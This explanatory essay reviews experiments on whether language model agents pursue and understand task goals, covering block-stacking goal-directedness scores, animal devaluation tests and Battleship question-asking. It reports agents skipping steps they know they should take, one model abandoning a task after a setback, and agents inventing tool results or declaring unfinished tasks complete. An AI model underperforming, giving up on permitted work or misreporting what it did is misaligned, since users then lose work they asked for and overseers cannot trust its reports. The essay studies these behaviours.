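# Do language model agents understand the goals of their tasks? The evidence from experiments

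## What it means for an agent to understand its objective

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A language model agent runs such a model in a loop, in which it reads the situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. People use these agents to change computer code, search websites and do office tasks, and researchers have had them play games, bargain and solve puzzles. Much of what the agents do looks purposeful, but it is harder to tell whether an agent understands its task objective, the outcome it is meant to bring about. An agent can reach that outcome for reasons that have little to do with the objective, or understand the objective and still fail.

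### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a company's sales for March and save the total in a file called "report". The model receives the request as text, along with a list of the tools it may use. It writes a line or two of reasoning, such as "the figures are probably in the sales folder", and then a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names an action. Here the action is listing the folder's contents. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs it and adds the list of files to the model's text. The model reads the longer text, reasons again, opens the March file, and continues until it has calculated and saved the total. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the same loop for agents that act in the physical world and gives the usual stopping rule, which is that a response with no tool call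 ends the task.

The harness also controls what the model can remember. If it deletes early messages to save space, the instruction to save a file may be lost, and an agent that then stops after the addition has not misread its instructions. It therefore makes sense to study the model and harness as a unit. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this, testing 22 configurations drawn from 15 models and seven harnesses.

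An agent's policy, written π(a | s), is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The policy is usually somewhat random because a model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same agent at the same junction may turn left on one run and right on the next. Experimenters estimate the policy by running the agent many times and counting how often it takes each action in each situation.

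A policy only describes behaviour. A long table that lists an action for every possible situation has a policy, but nobody would say the table understands its task. It lacks a world model, an internal representation of the task's state and mechanics that can predict what actions will do. The mechanics are the rules by which actions change the situation. In the sales task, one rule is that saving a file under an existing name destroys the old file. Researchers look for a world model in a language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes while processing its input.

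### Three questions

People who ask whether an agent understands its objective may be asking any of these:

1. Does the agent pursue the goal? Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour selected for its expected effect on a goal, so it changes when the goal or the effects change.
2. Does the agent know what the goal is? The instructions may state it, or leave the agent to work it out.
3. Does the agent know the task mechanics?

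The answers to these questions can differ for the same agent. One agent might restate the request perfectly and know how files work, yet stop after the addition without saving the report. Another might save a thousand correct reports by copying the steps of a worked example, with no representation of what a folder is, and fail once somebody rearranges the folders.

An agent can also competently pursue a goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game-playing agent (not a language model) that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, a partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert", a partner that takes a wrong order, the agent followed it too, steering around obstacles while accumulating penalties that it could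 observe. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map because it could no longer navigate well. The agent that followed the anti-expert could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal. Success in training could not have revealed this, because following the partner and visiting the spheres in order produced the same path.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent whenever its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not the agent represents that goal internally. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

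### Four ways to fail the same task

Now suppose the sales agent stops and there is no report. Huang and colleagues use a very similar case to show that knowing an outcome is not enough to determine its cause.

The agent may have lacked an ability the task required. Perhaps the March file held 40,000 rows in several currencies, and the agent could not convert and add the amounts.

The agent may have held a false belief about the situation. *Aegis* (2025), a catalogue of failures in agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 models, records agents that were wrong about which folder they were working in and so carried out file operations in the wrong place. If that happened here, the total is correct but the report is saved in a folder where the user will not look.

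An agent may misread its objective. If it takes "report the total" to mean "tell me the total", it will answer in the chat window and stop. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists misinterpretation of the question as a separate failure type, which covers mistakes about what the question refers to and what constraints it sets.

Or the agent may have been able to complete the task but not done so. For example, it may have computed the total, written that it would save the file next, and then ended its turn without saving it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes this as unwillingness to employ a capability. The everyday phrase is "lack of effort", which here means that the agent does not use an ability it shows elsewhere. The phrase need not imply that the model finds anything tiring.

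An observer who sees only the missing file can swap one of these explanations for another almost without limit. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described the same difficulty with animals, whose behaviour shows what they want only if we know what they think, and vice versa. Bennett (1991), *How to read minds in behavior*, gives the deliberately absurd example of an animal that screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead, which fits the behaviour perfectly. Bennett rules out such explanations by tying beliefs to facts about the animal's surroundings and assuming that its basic desires stay fairly constant. Experimenters can tie beliefs to surroundings more closely for language model agents than for any animal, because they can record every word the model has read. The assumption of constant desires is less secure for these agents, because a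 single new instruction can redirect a model entirely, whereas evolution gives us reason to expect constancy in animals.

So experimenters change one thing at a time. They can give the agent the finished total and see whether it saves it, tell it which folder it is in, or have it restate the request before it begins. They can also assign the skipped step as a separate task. If the agent does the step on its own but skips it within a larger task, inability is an unlikely explanation, though still possible because a long task may degrade a model's performance.

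Huang and colleagues use a language model to automate a different check. For each failure, the model proposes a cause and then builds "sibling tasks" that keep the suspected trigger but change the rest of the task. For example, if an agent analyzed a spreadsheet but did not save the results to a file, a sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the results. The researchers attribute the error to the agent if there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, and to the original task if it never recurs. Even when an agent repeatedly fails to save the file, the check does not show whether it overlooked the requirement or noticed it and did not act on it.

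### Goals and habits

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. In the first half of the twentieth century, many thought that a rat learning a maze was only strengthening links between stimuli and movements, while Edward Tolman thought it was forming a map. Rats that had wandered through a maze without reward later learned the way to a reward faster than newcomers did, which suggests that they had already been building a map (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*).

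Later researchers drew on the dispute to define goal-directed action. On Dolan and Dayan's account, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion and credits them to the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson. A habit doesn't have to meet either criterion, because past reward has established it and a familiar cue triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value.

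The standard way to tell the two apart is outcome devaluation, which experimenters took up in the 1980s according to *Place vs. Response Learning*. The idea is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour stops. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, lays out the classic design:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
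2. In a separate phase, the experimenter gives the rat pellets and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and the same injections on different days and keeps its taste for them.
3. Both groups get access to the lever again, but pressing now delivers nothing.

Withholding the pellets in the last step matters because otherwise the rat could learn from each unpleasant mouthful to stop pressing, and even a pure habit would fade. Without pellets, a rat has a reason to press less than the control group only if it remembers what the lever used to bring and no longer wants it. A rat that keeps pressing anyway is acting from habit, even though it would refuse the pellet if one arrived.

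A rat's lever press can be goal-directed or habitual, and an observer can't tell which from the movement alone. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit when the lever works throughout a long session, whereas rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054. A companion test leaves the pellets attractive and instead breaks the causal link between pressing and food, so that food arrives just as often without a press. A goal-directed animal then presses less.

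*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a version of the devaluation test for language model agents. One copy of an agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length, both earning rewards for their responses to cues. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and tests the agent without feedback. The experimenter also tests the agent on which response earns which outcome, since an agent that keeps responding after devaluation may have a weak record of that connection. Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on texts about habits and may reproduce the pattern they describe. The paper therefore proposes having models from other developers forecast the result in advance, and not counting a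 match with the textbook pattern as evidence if those models forecast it.

An agent that keeps working for an outcome after it has been devalued may still have a goal, because the devaluation may have failed. Several studies devalued a food by letting people eat their fill of it, and classed those who kept working for it as acting out of habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. When they made the outcome cost money instead, habit-like responding became far rarer, and it was more likely among participants who had misunderstood the instructions about the change. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, report that thirst changes how hard a rat works for sugar water only if the rat has earlier tasted it while thirsty. An experimenter who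 did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rat had no goal. Likewise, if the sales agent still writes its report after a message saying that nobody needs it any more, the experimenter must establish that the agent received and understood the message before concluding that it lacked the goal.

### Separating understanding from surface patterns

A surface pattern is a regularity in wording, format or familiar examples that can be used to get right answers without representing the task's mechanics. Language models can draw on many such patterns from the solved problems in their training text, and on an ordinary task, following a pattern usually leads to the same action as following the task's rules. Heyes and Dickinson similarly argue that evolution can make a well-adapted animal look rational in its natural surroundings whatever goes on inside it, so only situations that differ from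 those surroundings can show whether it is.

One way to test whether an agent understands its objective is to change how the task looks while keeping its rules. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an agent that moves through a maze drawn in text characters. They reflect the maze, rotate it by 90 degrees, transpose it, or swap the start with the goal. None of these changes alters the length of the shortest route, so the agent should do worse only if it relies on a familiar arrangement instead of working from the layout. Bennett uses the same logic for alarm calls. If an animal gives the same call in response to dozens of different sights, sounds and smells that share nothing except that each is evidence of a predator, the simplest explanation is that the animal thinks a predator is near.

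One way to test understanding is to change a task's rules while keeping its appearance. In one of Arghal and colleagues' mazes, a key opens a door that blocks the way. In another, the door is gone and the key is still there but useless. An agent that goes for the key anyway is responding to what keys usually mean. Shah and colleagues found this kind of error in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the model asked for the values of exactly two unknowns before working out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The anti-expert is another example, since it looked like the old partner but was no longer a reliable guide.

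Before an agent acts, the experimenter can ask it what a given action would do. Psychologists routinely use such checks with people. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, for example, excluded 16 of their 123 students for failing to link the pictures on the screen to the right rewards. A prediction question can expose an agent that wins by copying moves. The answers can also mislead, because an agent may recite a rule that it ignores in play, or act on a regularity that it never puts into words. Schulz and Scheuber draw the relevant distinction between an ability, which is what a model can do when a request calls for it, and a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact.

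A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the position of the goal, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the agent may not use it. A stronger experiment alters the activations and observes how the agent behaves. If the input text stays the same, it cannot explain any change in behaviour.

One test compares an agent's moves with those of an optimal player. In a small enough task, an ordinary search algorithm can find the best move from every position. Arghal and colleagues score each of their agent's steps against such a solution, which is far more informative than counting the mazes it solves. But an agent can play imperfectly for any of the four reasons the sales report might be missing, and Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence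 of a goal. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model's performance with the best result that its own separately measured abilities would allow.

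## Building towers from blocks: do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt and colleagues made this comparison in a simulated world of toy blocks on a table. The agent writes a command such as "pick up a" or "stack a on b", and a program returns the new state of the table. Most of the models could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was their only task, but they did much worse when they needed the estimate to build a tower.

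### A score that allows for ability

Researchers had often counted ability as part of goal-directedness. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, defined it as a model's ability to steer the world towards a particular outcome, which takes both an intention and the competence to carry it out. They were worried about agents with bad goals, and an incompetent agent poses less danger. But on that definition a weak model doing its best can score below a strong model that hardly tries. Everitt and colleagues wanted to tell these cases apart, so they defined capability-conditioned goal-directedness, or GD:

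GD = (E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)]) / (max E[R(π′)] − E[R(π₀)])

R is the return, the total reward from one run of the task, which is the height of the tower here. E is the average over many runs. The agent's policy is π, and π₀ is a baseline policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. The maximum is over all policies π′ with the same level of the relevant abilities as the agent, so it is the best average return those abilities allow. The denominator is the range between random play and full use of ability, and GD is the fraction of that range the agent covers.

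An agent scores 0 if it performs at chance, below 0 if it does worse than chance, and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. An agent with poor abilities can therefore score 1 on a task that it performs badly. A score above 1 means that the experimenter has underestimated the agent's abilities, because an agent can't perform better than its abilities allow.

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm high. It can measure them, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The best tower is 17 cm, but the 8 cm block is hard to tell from the 7.5 cm one. With one reading of each, the agent will put those two in the wrong order about 32% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each cuts the typical error to a third and the chance of a wrong order to about 9%.

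Now suppose that this agent takes nine readings when somebody asks it only for a block's height. With that precision, its towers should average 16.96 cm. The three possible towers are 17, 16.5 and 15.5 cm high, so random choice would average 16.33 cm. If the agent's actual towers average 16.6 cm, then

GD = (16.60 − 16.33) / (16.96 − 16.33) ≈ 0.43

The score is not enough to identify what went wrong. An agent that measured each block once and stacked the two that looked tallest would average about 16.76 cm, for a GD of 0.69. This agent must be doing something worse, such as picking blocks without measuring them in some runs. The scale can also be lenient, since an agent that took only one reading per block, a ninth of the readings it takes elsewhere, would still get more than two thirds of the full score.

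### Four tasks and five abilities

In the actual experiment there were three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, with the same 10% noise. Everitt and colleagues told the agents that readings might be noisy, that several readings would give a better idea of the true height, and that they could take as many as they liked. There were four main tasks:

- **Information Gathering** is the task in the example above: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
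- In **Cognitive Effort**, the agent knows every height and must divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. It only has to state its answer. Five blocks allow 15 divisions.
- In **Plan and Execute**, the agent must also build the towers. The program has a 20% chance of replacing an action with a random one, and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant excerpt from Wikipedia to its reply.
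- The **Combined** task is Plan and Execute without the heights, so the agent has to start by measuring.

To find out what each model could do, the researchers gave it five smaller tasks. It had to estimate the height of one block, list the possible divisions, work out the height of the lower tower in a given division, pick the best division from a list with the heights filled in, and build a specified division.

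They then used a simulation to predict what these abilities should achieve together. For Information Gathering it works like this:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. For each block, draw at random one of the errors that the model made when estimating a height was its only job, and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and record the true height of the tower they make.
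4. Record the height of a tower made from two random blocks as well.

After 10,000 repetitions, the average from step 3 estimates full-ability performance and the average from step 4 estimates random play. The simulation for the other tasks has more stages. It draws the number of divisions that the model produced, generates that many, adds the model's typical arithmetic error to each, and chooses the one that looks best. It then misplaces as many blocks as the model tends to misplace when choosing and building.

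Step 3 assumes that an agent with good estimates never stacks the wrong two blocks. A mistake here lowers the agent's GD even when lack of effort didn't cause it.

### Fewer measurements in larger tasks

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times at each number of blocks. They excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. These runs came mostly from the smaller models.

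Most of the models fell short of a GD of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and chance could explain their small shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task. In one Combined run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. The last three readings must have been too high, since no block was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then added "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a suboptimal pair of towers.

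A model could have high goal-directedness (GD) but low success, or the reverse. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built towers about as well within the larger task as in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower GD because they were nearly perfect at building towers in isolation but no better than the other models at the whole task.

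The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. I would expect some agreement anyway, because the tasks share an environment and the Combined task includes the work of the other three.

Two further tests ranked the models similarly to GD. In the first, the agent has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower blows down when it reaches a preset height, and the agent can then stop or start again. A GPT-4 model stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, writing that the wind might make the task infeasible. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15. The ranking on this test matched the GD ranking except for the order of the Gemini models. The second test counts how many measurements a model takes when its only task is to estimate a height. Everitt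 and colleagues compared medians because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. They warn that the count cannot distinguish deliberate persistence from habit.

A model may also give up because it thinks it is unlikely to succeed. *Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, reports "motivation failures" in which a model drops an idea after one negative result, and contrasts this with a cat that works at a locked food container for twenty days. But the paper also suggests that the model does not know how often first experiments fail because of a bug. A model that underestimates this could give up however much it wanted to succeed. The GPT-4 model that stopped after one gust of wind may have made the same kind of mistake.

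### Telling a model to try harder

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers in Information Gathering when the researchers added "Really go for it" to its instructions, and worse ones, especially with five blocks, when they added that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Even with encouragement, its towers were still far shorter than its abilities would allow.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks that ranged from coding to creative writing. Telling a model that its task was futile or meaningless reliably reduced the quality and length of its work. Positive messages, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, raised the models' reported motivation but had mixed effects on their work.

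A drop in effort after a discouraging message is hard to interpret as a lack of goal-directedness, because a goal-directed agent should work less once the outcome is worthless, as in the devaluation test for rats. The model may also treat "there is no point in trying hard" as an instruction.

Asking models how motivated they are does not separate motivation from ability. Nahum and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own motivation predicted which of two tasks they would choose, and correlated with the quality of their work at about 0.33 to 0.41. But the ratings rose with a model's reported mastery of a task as well as with its reported interest.

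### Is the ceiling really full ability?

If a model does less than it can on the subtasks too, the simulation underestimates its abilities and its GD is too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task requires less motivation than a large one. They argue that otherwise either the models would have scored 1 or the length of the conversation would explain the shortfall, and neither was the case.

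This supports the claim that the models tried less hard in the larger tasks, but it does not show that they tried their hardest in the small ones. They could take unlimited readings without penalty, yet in the published examples of height estimation, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after five. Five readings leave a typical error of about 4.5%, and twenty would halve it. So a GD of 1 means that the agent does as well in the large task as its usual effort in the small ones would predict, and that effort may be well below its best.

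The researchers also use the height estimation task in two ways that conflict somewhat. They treat the accuracy of a model's estimates as a measure of ability and the number of readings behind them as a measure of motivation, although more readings generally make the estimates more accurate. A careful model that takes many readings therefore raises its own measured ability, which makes a score of 1 harder to reach, while a model that is equally careless on every task can score 1.

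Taking fewer readings in a larger task can also be sensible. If one block reads 5 cm and the others read 9 cm, an agent trying to build the tallest tower gains little by measuring the short one again. Everitt and colleagues reply that this would justify the models' taking fewer readings only if their arrangements were still optimal, and most were not. The choice of readings matters as well as the number, and a good reading has high expected information gain, which is the average amount by which it will reduce uncertainty. In one successful run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two blocks that looked tallest four times each and the other two only once each. A second reading of the third-tallest block would probably have been more useful than a fourth reading of either of the top two.

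The wording of the instructions may partly explain why the models' shortfall was clearest in gathering information. All the models needed a nudge to recognise that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best, so the researchers told them that the problem effectively requires checking every division. With this hint, several models scored 1 on Cognitive Effort. The researchers gave no equally strong hint about measuring. A version of the experiment that recommended repeated measurements could show how much of the shortfall came from models not realising that these were worth taking.

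### Could training for brevity explain the shortfall?

Developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish quickly, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge could conflict with stacking blocks precisely. They compare such a model to an animal that saves energy while it looks for food. GD would still correctly measure how far the model pursues the goal in its instructions, but a low score might reflect a competent trade-off between that goal and another that the experimenter isn't scoring, rather than a lack of drive.

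In one check, they had the Gemini models estimate each block's height in turn, all within one conversation, and then build the towers. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so a long conversation is not the main reason for the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. The check doesn't rule out the brevity explanation, because each estimate was a separate request, and a model that tends to deal briefly with each request could still take several readings of every block. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash took three readings of each of three blocks.

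Later work suggests that training does shape how much information an agent gathers, and that it can correct both too little inspection and too much. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) compares a model before and after training in games with hidden rules. In one game, the untrained version spent too early and could no longer afford an item it knew would be valuable, while the trained version first examined all eight items. In another, the untrained version paid 134 to inspect all 14 candidates and ended with a net loss of 40.71. The trained version stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, chose the same candidate and made 66.29.

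Users of some newer models can also choose how much effort the model puts in. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher settings often lead to more checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest settings, its average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The extra checking did not reliably improve results. A GD score for such a model would apply only to the effort setting used in the test.

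### Weak pursuit or weak planning?

An agent can have every ability on the experimenter's list and still be bad at combining them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents which get most of their individual tool calls right often fail the whole task. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that models fail on composite tasks when the logical steps are intermixed. If combining skills is itself an ability, it belongs in the denominator of the GD formula. Leaving it out sets the ceiling too high, and an agent that plans poorly then scores as if it were pursuing its goal weakly.

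Everitt and colleagues answer that in their logs the models nearly always took the right overall approach and understood that they should measure first and then compare arrangements. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should probably take more readings is good evidence of this, because the model had identified the step that it then skipped. Other failures look more like losing track of the task. In one Plan and Execute run, the agent correctly decided to set block a against a tower of b and c, but then stacked a on c. It later commented on an excerpt about language models and declared its task complete. The lower tower was 5.1 cm high when it could have been 8.9 cm.

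A model that states the right step but doesn't take it may not be unwilling. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this pattern the "knowing-doing gap". Its test asks the model Gemma 2 27B to calculate which of several options a standard exploration rule would choose, and then to act on the result. The paper describes such models as incapable of acting on what they know, whereas Everitt and colleagues describe a similar pattern as unwillingness.

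Asking for one estimate at a time cannot show whether poor planning explains the failure, because it shortens each request as well as removing the need to plan. A better test would keep the large task whole but give the agent a complete plan, such as taking five readings of every block and then comparing all the divisions. If the agent then did well, it had probably failed earlier because it lacked a plan. If it still stopped after one reading, poor planning would be a much less likely explanation.

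### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but left them out of the GD results because they often invented the environment's replies. A model might write a command to measure a block and then make up the measurement, which makes it impossible to score how well it uses real ones. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports a related problem, that enhancing a model's reasoning makes it more prone to hallucinations involving tools.

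Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the GD test on models released in 2026, and the original tasks may now be too easy to reveal much. *GDM paper*, an online commentary, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and concludes that the test could not show whether a later model was more goal-directed. This conclusion is less convincing for Information Gathering, where Gemini 2.0 Flash had plenty of room to improve even after encouragement. The commentary also notes that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts whose results predict the result of the whole task.

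The nearest newer experiments compare models with simple scripted strategies, so unlike GD they do not adjust for ability. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution in a hidden landscape with tempting but inferior alternatives. With 36 queries to search a branching tree, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum reward, while a script of a few lines reached 94%. Models often did better when the researchers divided the same number of queries among several independent attempts and kept the best result. An optimal player would gain nothing from this on these tasks, so the models could get more out of their queries than they did in a single attempt.

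*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) comes closer to the block experiment. In a simulated protein laboratory, agents have 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. They can use each measurement to test a new candidate or to repeat a test on one they have already tried. On an artificial set of candidates, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used between 75% and 94% of their measurements on repeats. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. A simple script that used 24% on repeats ended with a better candidate than any of the five models.

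The models that repeated themselves most seem to have lacked ideas more than effort. On real protein data, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per run. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, they repeated themselves less and made much better final choices. Someone who saw only the original runs could easily have concluded that the models weren't trying.

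Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake. In 78% of its runs on the artificial set, it measured its final choice only once. Brevity does not explain this well, because the model sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before a single round of measurements.

Some of the repetition also looks habitual. In a separate test, Karim and Keon told three of the models that every reading was exact, so a repeat could reveal nothing new. The models still spent between 24% and 56% of their measurements on repeats. With noisy readings the share rose to between 62% and 95%, so the models did take the usefulness of a repeat into account.

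## Choosing questions: Battleship and hidden automata

The block experiment showed that models took too few measurements when they had a tower to build, but it could not quantify the value of each measurement they skipped. In Battleship, a program can calculate the value of every question before the agent asks it. A related experiment required agents to discover how a hidden machine works, and compared their questions with those of algorithms that never waste a question.

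### Collaborative Battleship

*A Llama Sunk My Battleship!*, which used an early version of the Battleship test, reported that language models asked much worse questions than people did. In October 2025, Gabriel Grand, Valerio Pepe and colleagues at MIT and Harvard published a study of whole games. *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (MIT News, 2026) describes the game as a partnership between a "captain" and a "spotter".

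Four ships, each two to five squares long, lie on an eight-by-eight grid. The Captain starts with a blank grid and on each turn either fires at a square or asks the Spotter a question. The Spotter can see the ships but may answer only yes or no, since otherwise the Captain could ask for all the coordinates. The team has 40 shots and 15 questions, and it loses if it runs out of shots before sinking every ship. Questions don't use shots, so a good Captain asks the ones that will prevent the most misses.

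The researchers recruited 42 people online and had them play in pairs, with a bonus of 20 cents for each hit and a deduction of 10 cents for each miss. The games produced 931 questions for which the researchers could agree on the right answer.

### What a question is worth

Suppose ten boards are still possible and equally likely. The Captain's uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is roughly the number of times the Captain would have to halve the list to get down to one board. A question whose answer is yes on five of the boards leaves five boards whether the Spotter says yes or no. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the Captain gains exactly 1 bit.

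Now take a question whose answer is yes on only one of the ten. A yes settles everything and gains 3.32 bits, but it comes only one time in ten. A no leaves nine boards and gains 0.152 bits. The average is

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.47 bits

This average is the expected information gain. If p is the probability of a yes and the Spotter never errs, it equals

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

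H is largest when p is one half, which is why an even split is the best a yes/no question can do.

Spotters do make mistakes. If an answer is wrong with probability ε, the Captain hears yes either because the true answer is yes and the Spotter reports it correctly, or because the true answer is no and the Spotter gets it wrong. Together these have probability p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and

expected information gain = H(p′) − H(ε)

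H(p′) measures how unpredictable the reply is. Some of that unpredictability comes from the Spotter's mistakes, which carry no information about the ships, so the formula subtracts H(ε). If 10% of answers are wrong, an even split is worth 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the one-in-ten question falls from 0.47 to about 0.21 bits. Grand and colleagues assumed this error rate throughout, so no question in their study could be worth more than 0.53 bits.

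### From questions to programs

Calculating p requires working out on which boards the answer would be yes. The researchers therefore had a language model translate each question into a short Python program. For "Does E7 have a part of a ship?", the program looks up square E7 and returns true unless it is water. Each program receives the Captain's partial view as well as a full board, because some questions, such as whether a row contains any undiscovered ships, depend on both.

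Running the program on the real board gives the Spotter's answer, and running it on imaginary boards gives p. There are about a billion valid boards, too many to try them all for every question, so the method uses a sample:

1. Draw many boards at random that obey the rules and match the squares revealed so far.
2. Run each candidate question's program on all of them. The share that returns yes is p.
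3. After the Spotter replies, multiply the weight of every board that agrees with the reply by 0.9 and the weight of every board that disagrees by 0.1. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one, and use them when calculating the next p.

The resulting values depend on the assumption that Spotters err at random, but people's errors are not always random. One Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical. It wasn't, but the Spotter answered yes, and the Captain's next shot hit the green ship.

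### How people and models played

The researchers first tested 15 models as Spotters on questions that human players had asked. People had answered 92.5% of them correctly, and OpenAI's reasoning models GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini did about as well. GPT-4o answered 67.7% correctly and GPT-4o mini 52.5%, barely better than chance, although both could see every ship. When the models reasoned step by step and wrote a program instead of answering directly, GPT-4o rose to 88.8% and GPT-4o mini to 82.8%. People did about as well on questions that depended on earlier turns or had unclear wording as on simple ones, but GPT-4o's direct answers fell from 72.8% correct on simple questions to 60.4% on these.

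Only three models played as Captain because full games are expensive. Each played 54 games, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. A Captain that finds every ship but misses as often as it hits would score 0.67.

| Captain | Targeting score | Bits per question | Questions worth nothing | Questions per game |
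|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 |
| People | 0.615 | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 |
| Program that never asks | 0.614 | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 |
| Random shots | 0.317 | – | – | 0 |

GPT-5 asked better questions than people did and needed about 23 shots per game, compared with about 28 for people. It had a slight advantage because its Spotter answered correctly 94% of the time. The people were also not specialists, and Pepe told MIT News that expert players are still hard for any model to beat.

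The program that never asks questions fires at the square most likely to hold a ship, given the hits and misses so far. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout (a small model from Meta), did much worse than this program, even though they used nearly all of their 15 questions.

### What the added calculations changed

The researchers then handed parts of the Captain's job to programs. One has the model propose up to ten questions and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. Another chooses the shots, firing at the square that holds a ship on the largest weighted share of sampled boards. Under a timing rule, the Captain shoots instead of asking if its best chance of a hit now is more than 95% of the best chance it could expect after the next question.

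| Targeting score | Model alone | Program picks questions | Program picks shots | Both | Both, with timing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.685 | 0.741 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.722 | not tested |

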